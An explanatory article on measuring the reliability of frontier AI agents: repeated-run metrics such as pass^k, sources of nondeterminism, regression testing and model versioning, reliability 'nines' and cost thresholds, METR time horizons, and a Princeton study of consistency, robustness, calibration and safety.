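# Everyday reliability and regression testing in the evaluation of frontier AI models

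## What reliability means and how frontier models are tested

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers introduce each new version with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Those scores mostly measure how many hard tasks the model solved, rather than whether it would solve them again tomorrow or can still handle what the previous version handled. Engineers have long called the first of these concerns reliability, meaning how dependably a system does what it can do. They address the second with regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of checks after every change to find what the change broke.

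In an illustration from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an airline's AI agent approves a customer's refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, although the wording, the order and the airline's policy are the same each time. An agent is a model that works through several steps on its own using tools, in this case a bookings database. Inconsistent decisions mean that customers in identical circumstances can get different answers, which exposes the airline to complaints and possibly to lawsuits.

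If the policy does allow the refund, the agent has the capability, since capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under test conditions. But it lacks consistency, the part of reliability that concerns repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions. Reliability also covers small changes in input (the agent approves a request for a "refund" but denies one for "my money back") and changes of version (it approves the request in May but denies it after an update in June).

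The classical engineering definition of reliability is stricter. It is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition fits AI agents badly because it requires an agreed notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. A water pump has all of these. But if an agent grants the right refund after skipping the identity check, it is debatable whether it has failed, and its customers can type anything. So researchers measure parts of reliability instead. Some include whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and how much harm its failures do, but dependability across runs and inputs is closest to the classical idea.

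### Three scores for repeated attempts

Researchers score repeated attempts in three ways. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

Pass@k comes from code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early Codex models on 164 short programming problems. One model solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k is useful when an automatic test can pick out the one program that works. A refund request has no such test, and the customer sees only one answer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

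To estimate either, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and averages these expressions over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In this example, a task succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and k = 2. The ten runs form 45 possible pairs. The two failures form one pair, so the other 44 contain at least one success. Both runs succeed in the 28 pairs formed from the eight successes. The same counting gives the following results for the refund agent, which succeeded in 3 of 5 runs.

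| Score | 8 of 10 runs succeed | 3 of 5 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| pass@2 | 44/45 = 0.978 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| pass^2 | 28/45 = 0.622 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

Counting pairs avoids the bias that comes from calculating pass@k and pass^k directly from the observed rate. For the first task, that calculation would give 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 for pass@2 and 0.8² = 0.64 for pass^2. Chen and colleagues warn about this bias for pass@k, and it also affects pass^k. The observed rate is a noisy estimate of the true rate p, and its square is too large on average by p(1 − p)/n.

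Pass@1 alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random. Suppose one agent always solves the same eight of ten tasks and never the other two, while a second has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 0.80. The first also has a pass^2 of 0.80, and its operator can send the two tasks it always fails to a human. The second has a pass^2 of 0.64 and may fail any of the ten tasks.

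Real agents fall somewhere in between. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, then a leading model, on retail tasks in 2024, it had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it evidently did some tasks almost always and others seldom. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate per trial, whose chance of passing three trials is 0.75³, or about 42%. That calculation is right for a single task, but it gives only a lower bound for a benchmark whose tasks vary in difficulty.

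### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the same request always produces the same text.

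In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which varies with how many people are sending requests. A change in traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's probability. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can make the model pick a different one, which affects everything it writes afterwards.

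The company sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 seconds with the faster of two early versions.

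Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same result. Variation affects agents more, because each step builds on the last. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same tasks and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and ended up pursuing different solutions. Tools add more variation, for instance when a search times out in only one run.

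Lowering the temperature never reduced the spread between runs in the same experiments, and the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the two harnesses tested. Even perfectly repeatable software would guarantee the same output only when the input is identical to the last character, and that output could still be wrong, such as an agent denying the refund every time.

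### The layers of a deployed product

The product customers call "the model" has several layers, and a developer can change any one of them without changing the others.

- The weights are the numbers that training produces. A new set of weights is a new model in the strict sense.
- The serving software runs the weights on the developer's machines, groups requests into batches and draws the tokens.
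- The harness is the software around the model (instructions, tools, memory) through which people test it or buy it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one.
- The instructions are the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. They belong to the harness, but an operator can rewrite them in a minute.
- The effort setting fixes how much computation the model spends reasoning before it answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic treats the choice of effort level as separate from the choice of model.

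Scores and failures both depend on the whole stack that produced them, and the outer layers can matter as much as the weights. According to Anthropic's guide, the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. After staff corrected faulty grading and tasks and moved it to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test infrastructure can also move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

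### Regressions and version names

A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. A regression test is a fixed set of checks that a team reruns after every change to find regressions. In ordinary software, one failed check usually means the change broke something. With a language model, a check may fail even when nothing has changed. An unchanged agent with an 80% success rate on a task will pass six or fewer of ten runs about 12% of the time. Testers therefore have to compare success rates over many runs or build the test from tasks the model almost never fails.

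Anthropic recommends the second course. Its guide separates capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate so that a team has something to improve, from regression tests, which should pass nearly 100% of the time so that any drop signals a fault. Once an agent reliably passes the tasks in a capability test, the team can move them into the regression suite. According to the guide, 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start. Anthropic's training material adds that every incident in live use should become a permanent test, and that the suite should run on a schedule and whenever someone edits the agent's instructions.

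Average scores are a poor guide to regressions, because gains on some requests can hide losses on others. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a request that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. A version that gains ten tasks and loses five has a better average, but users who relied on those five tasks now have broken workflows. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reproduces a 2023 passage in which OpenAI warned that a new model might do worse on some tasks even when most metrics had improved, and gave this as the reason for letting customers stay on an old version.

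Whether a customer stays on an old version of a model depends on the name they request. A snapshot is a model name tied to one fixed version, while an alias is a name that the developer can point at a new one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that requests for "gpt-5.6" would go to "gpt-5.6-sol". A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* told customers that aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and advised using fixed versions for live products. According to the current edition, every Claude model ID is now a snapshot, and only the short names of models before the 4.6 generation remain aliases. Anthropic also states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing ID.

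That gives real but limited protection to anyone who builds on the model directly. Server load still varies by the minute, and a person who uses the model through an app gets whatever harness and instructions the app uses that day. A silent change is a change in the behaviour of a deployed service that keeps the same name, made without telling users.

### Testing before launch

Before a launch, the developer connects the new model to a harness and runs it through benchmarks. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, judges each attempt at a task. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues, the grader is a program, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that worked. The developer averages the results over all tasks, and that average, formally called pass@1, is the headline score in the announcement and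 on leaderboards. Bjarnason and colleagues report that running each task once is standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards. When they ran each of their configurations ten times, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A single-run score also can't be used to calculate pass^2, however large the benchmark, because the formula needs at least two runs per task.

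### What the claim of neglect amounts to

Some researchers test for reliability, and companies test for it internally. Yao and colleagues introduced the pass^k metric in 2024, and some researchers use it; a recent example is *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools. Anthropic's guide explains pass^k and mentions that Descript, which makes video-editing software, regularly runs one test suite for quality and a separate one for regressions.

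Some researchers and companies measure reliability, but developers seldom report it when they launch a model, and the market seldom rewards it. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers give pass@1 as the only metric and that too few state how many runs it is based on. In *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton study that the refund example comes from, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the field judges agents by a single number, the average success rate. A developer can climb a leaderboard by raising that average two points, but not by making its agent's results more repeatable at the same average. Because companies don't publish most of their internal testing, outsiders also can't tell which companies test carefully and which hardly test.

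The claim would be false if launch documents routinely reported results over repeated runs, or listed the tasks on which a new version does worse than the old one. It would be doubtful if leaderboards ranked models on such figures, or if large customers used them to choose suppliers.

Other evidence could show that the claim is true but unimportant. Reliability may simply follow from capability. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, though they think current models are far from that point. A weaker version of this argument can be tested. If pass@1 closely predicted pass^k across models, publishing both would add little. Buyers may also be right not to care much about reliability, at least for now. Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the output before it takes effect, and when someone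 always checks, an inconsistent answer wastes a few minutes. This argument weakens as agents start to act without review.

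## How many nines of reliability a deployed system needs

Engineers count reliability in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance software, calls improving reliability a "march of nines" because, in his experience, every nine takes about as much effort as the one before.

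### What a failure costs

Suppose a correct result is worth V to the operator, a failure that nobody notices costs C, and leaving the agent switched off is worth nothing. An agent with success rate p then earns pV − (1 − p)C per task on average. That is more than zero only if

p > C / (V + C)

If the airline's refund agent saves $5 of staff time when it is right and costs $95 in complaints and corrections when it is wrong, it has to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth running unattended. At $495 per wrong decision the threshold is 99%, and at $4,995 it is 99.9%. Once a failure costs much more than a success saves, a tenfold rise in the cost of failure adds one nine to the requirement.

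Human review lowers the threshold. Let a reviewer cost R per task and catch a share d of the failures, and assume that a caught failure costs nothing more, because a person then handles the request as before. The agent is worth using if

p > (R + (1 − d)C) / (V + (1 − d)C)

With a $1 review that catches 90% of wrong decisions, the refund agent breaks even at a success rate of 72%. Review is worthwhile while the expected loss it prevents, d(1 − p)C, is greater than its cost, R, which in this example holds up to a success rate of 98.8%. So the airline should leave the agent off below 72%, review every decision between 72% and 98.8%, and let it act alone above that. The agent would break even without review at 95%, but review still saves more than it costs at that rate.

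All of this depends on the reviewers staying alert. When the system succeeds 98% of the time, they see 49 good decisions for every bad one. If they start to skim and catch only half of the bad decisions, the review costs a dollar per decision but saves only 95 cents.

People who are content with average accuracy usually have supervised work in mind, where failures are easy to spot, retry or correct. OpenAI's researchers are an example. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates are well below one nine (90%). Yet the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices that OpenAI's researchers don't pay, and the median survey answer was that keeping the agents for three months would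 be worth 30% of the team's computing power. The researchers also do a lot of checking. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), a news report on the same figures, mentions complaints about low-quality output that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

Safety engineers start with irreversible failures when they set reliability targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite two such targets. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for safety equipment, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. These targets cover only dangerous failures, so a frozen seat-back screen doesn't count toward the aviation limit.

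An average success rate gives both kinds of failure the same weight. If one wrong refund decision in a thousand also exposes customer records and costs the airline $1 million, the average cost of a failure rises from $95 to about $1,095, and the threshold for unattended use rises from 95% to 99.5%. The airline could try to improve the agent enough to meet the new threshold, or it could remove the agent's access to the records, which would return the threshold to 95%. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score because an average would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% look good.

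### How small failure rates add up

Long tasks need more nines per step than short ones. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

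An agent needs one more nine per step to do a task ten times as long with the same success rate.

This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task, which is often false. A coding agent that runs its own tests can find a mistake and fix it. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step effectively rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success, since an agent that misreads a file early on may base everything that follows on the misreading.

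Differences between tasks also affect the completion rate. Suppose that no step fails on half of an agent's tasks, and each step fails 2% of the time on the other half. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but if each task takes 100 steps, the agent completes all of the first half and 13% of the second, or 57% overall.

Suppose two agents both average 60% on a set of tasks, but one always solves the same tasks and the other fails at random. The chance that all five attempts at a task succeed (pass^5) is 60% for the first agent and 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, for the second. If the operator can run five attempts and check them automatically, only one needs to succeed, and the chance of that (pass@5) is still 60% for the first agent but 99% for the second. An operator should therefore prefer the first agent unless they can easily check results.

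Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe the general case through the spread of success rates across tasks. In their example, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, so it averages 35%. Squaring that average gives a 12% chance of succeeding twice in a row on a task. The true chance, pass^2, is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8², or 19%. The difference of nearly 7 points equals the variance of the success rates. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries are a poor remedy on long tasks because each failed attempt takes a lot of time and computation.

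METR, a research organisation, runs each of its test tasks several times, so its data show where real agents fall between these extremes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### From the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon

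METR's data also give an idea of how far frontier models are from two nines on longer work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Length is the time a skilled human needs, and agents are usually several times faster. METR times experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

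The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thought that compounding might explain the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% horizon T₅₀ is its half-life:

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

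Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon at success rate p is therefore ln(p) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8 min 42 s |
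| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 52 s |

Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, Ord expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine to take two more years. If horizons double every four months, each further nine takes about 13 months.

METR's 80% horizons make it possible to check the formula.

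| Model | 50% horizon (METR) | 80% horizon (Ord's formula) | 80% horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The first two rows use METR's original tasks, and the others use a larger set from January 2026. The formula is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, but too optimistic for all the later models.

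These estimates are rough. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first, from February 2026. The next month, METR (2026) lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, because its suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are still getting harder to measure.

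Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. In his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. His estimate for human experts was 0.37, so their success drops off even more slowly on long tasks.

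For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means better results on very long tasks and worse ones on short tasks. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% has a 99% horizon of about 31 seconds, instead of the 8 minutes 42 seconds in the table. The 99% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, a constant rate implies about 4 minutes. METR's type of curve, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 7 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives 2.5 seconds. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve did, although the two fitted the data about equally well. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, and that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

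METR doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. If so, models will become more reliable at tasks of a given length over time, but a buyer can't tell from the trend alone how long that will take.

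It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as they work. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same kind of curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precise the data.

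Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant failure rate, two successful one-hour runs are as likely as one successful two-hour run, so the pass^2 curve should match the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. If failure rates fell during a task, the shift would be at least one doubling. Zhao's median estimate for 20 models in METR's newer data was 0.66 of a doubling, and none of the main analyses showed a shift clearly above one doubling. Zhao also cites a related estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that has the same implication. Requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, whereas constant failure rates would shorten it by a factor of four.

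So the failure rate may even rise as a task goes on, perhaps because mistakes pile up. Or tasks may get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. Zhao's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper is a preprint by a single author, its method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and its result for the newest models disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed with human experts. A count by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, which Zhao also cites, is more robust. They found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This is fairly good news for an operator, because it means that testing can find a set of tasks on which an agent is much more dependable than its average.

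Agents' time horizons seem to be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, Naam used internal data from two developers to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times experts who come to each task without background knowledge, and they take longer than an employee who knows the project. METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

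OpenAI's figures don't fit a constant failure rate either. At a constant rate, the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to 21% (46% squared) on tasks twice as long, but the company reported 35%. However, its researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and may pick only the long ones that look manageable.

### How many clean runs it takes

A company that needs 99.9% reliability also has to show that its agent achieves it. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. By convention, n runs without a failure rule out any f for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 runs without a failure support a claim of two nines (99%), and a claim of three nines requires about 3,000. If one run fails, the company needs about 4,700 runs in total.

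An agent with exactly three nines would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 runs without a failure. To have an even chance, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 4,300. A METR evaluation consists of roughly 1,000 runs, six per task. Even if a model succeeded in every run, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

It also matters which tasks the runs cover. A hundred runs on each of 30 tasks reveal a lot about those tasks and much less about the next customer's request. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

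(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / N) / M

Suppose there are 50 tasks, the average score is 60%, and the variance between tasks equals the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error is then 6.9 percentage points with one run per task and 5.1 with ten. More runs can't bring it below 4.9, but more tasks can, and those tasks have to resemble what customers ask for. The runs also have to be repeated whenever the developer updates the model or the operator rewrites its instructions, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

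Testing alone could not practically establish the aviation target, because it would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. Rabanser and colleagues note that the FAA requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Neither method is easy to apply to an agent whose output varies from run to run and whose customers can type anything. An operator who needs five or six nines of reliability against a particular disaster would have to get most of those nines from safeguards outside the model, such as ordinary software that blocks the dangerous action if the agent attempts it.

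## Experiments that run the same task many times

Yao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2024 with τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays a customer with a persona and a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier departure, and talks to the agent over several turns. The agent has the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing a database. It passes only if the database ends up in the state the task specifies, so an agent that is pleasant but issues the wrong refund fails.

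GPT-4o's pass^8 of about 25% comes from eight attempts at each task, but these attempts were not strictly identical because the simulated customer words its replies differently each time. On τ-bench and similar benchmarks, pass^k therefore reflects small changes in the conversation as well as the agent's own variation. This is useful to operators because their customers also vary in how they phrase things.

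### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure more than repeated success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash), on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA. People usually answer GAIA's questions correctly, but an agent has to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

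Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made tool calls fail at random, mostly with timeouts and server errors. They reformatted the data that the tools returned, for example changing a departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcript for rule violations.

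From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it performs them in the same order |
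| Consistency | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with reformatted data, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrases, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
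| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together, from the squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency is the metric that applies most directly to the airline agent that approves the same refund on three attempts out of five. For a task with an observed success rate of p̂, it is

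(2p̂ − 1)² = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂) / 0.25

The second form is easier to interpret because it subtracts from 1 the observed variance as a share of the largest possible variance. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p̂(1 − p̂), which is at most 0.25. Three successes in five give a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is 1 − 0.24/0.25 = 0.04. Four successes score 0.36 and five score 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

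A task that the agent fails in all five runs also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a metric separate from accuracy, and an operator can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks. But an agent that rarely succeeds can therefore get a high score.

The average over tasks also equals 1 − 4(pass@1 − pass^2), if pass^2 is computed by squaring each task's observed success rate and averaging the results. An agent that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two therefore scores 1, while one that succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task scores 1 − 4(0.80 − 0.64) = 0.36.

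Four readers pointed out a mistake in this metric in an earlier preprint of the study. The authors corrected it in the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Outcome consistency figures from older copies are unreliable.

In their summary for the conference, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models became far more capable in two years but only slightly more reliable. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while agents on GAIA use the open web, where more can go wrong. They add that task difficulty or the test procedure may also explain the difference.

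Progress was uneven across the four dimensions. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The authors think this may be because large models have more ways of solving a task. Another possible reason is that the formula also rewards consistent failure. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions, which the authors attribute to low accuracy.

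Nearly all the agents coped well with faulty tools and reformatted data, but the fault test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the pseudocode in the study's appendix, the test software then retried the faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. An error therefore reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

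Paraphrases caused more trouble. Most leading models handled them well on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. A τ-bench request leads to one of a few valid actions however the customer words it. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may search for the wrong thing and base its later steps on the results.

Calibration clearly improved, especially in Claude models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it. An agent that gets 70% of questions right may therefore have an average confidence of 70% without its confidence showing which answers are wrong, which is of little help to an operator who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved in newer models, but confidence was even less useful than on GAIA. Every agent was overconfident, and for most of them, setting aside the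 least confident results worked no better than choosing at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The headline finding about overall reliability deserves some caution because the score is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the total. If an agent's outcome consistency rose from 0.4 to 0.7, its overall score would rise by only about 0.03. Tool-fault and environment robustness make up another two-ninths, and both were already so high that they could barely improve. A nearly flat overall score could therefore hide a change that customers would notice. The separate finding that outcome consistency stayed low is better evidence of a problem.

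Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that another harness might give different results, and that a language model judged safety. They add that running at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench sample is small, so each of its 26 tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points. The study ends with models from May 2026, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

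### What a few runs can show

Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on a task has a true outcome consistency of zero. But five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, so the measured score is always above zero. Over many such tasks, it averages 0.2.

For a single task, pass^k can be far too low. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The standard formula estimates its chance of eight successes in a row as C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. If its true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

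The formula is correct on average only because a few very high estimates balance many low ones. The table below lists the possible results for an agent whose true success rate is 80%.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

These estimates average 16.8%, which is the correct value. Across hundreds of tasks the errors largely cancel out, but on a single task the estimate will probably be near zero, and about one time in nine it will be 100%. Some researchers raise the observed success rate to the power k. This gives 16.8% for the agent with 8 successes in 10, but it is too high on average. For an agent with a true rate of 80%, the estimates average 29%. The only remedy is to run each task many more times than k.

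Average scores vary less between runs than results on individual tasks. Even if an agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each task in a 500-task benchmark, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. An agent can therefore get nearly the same average in two runs while succeeding on quite different tasks.

Scores can vary enough between runs to confuse comparisons between models. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise if it rests on a single run.

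### Twenty runs on 507 business tasks

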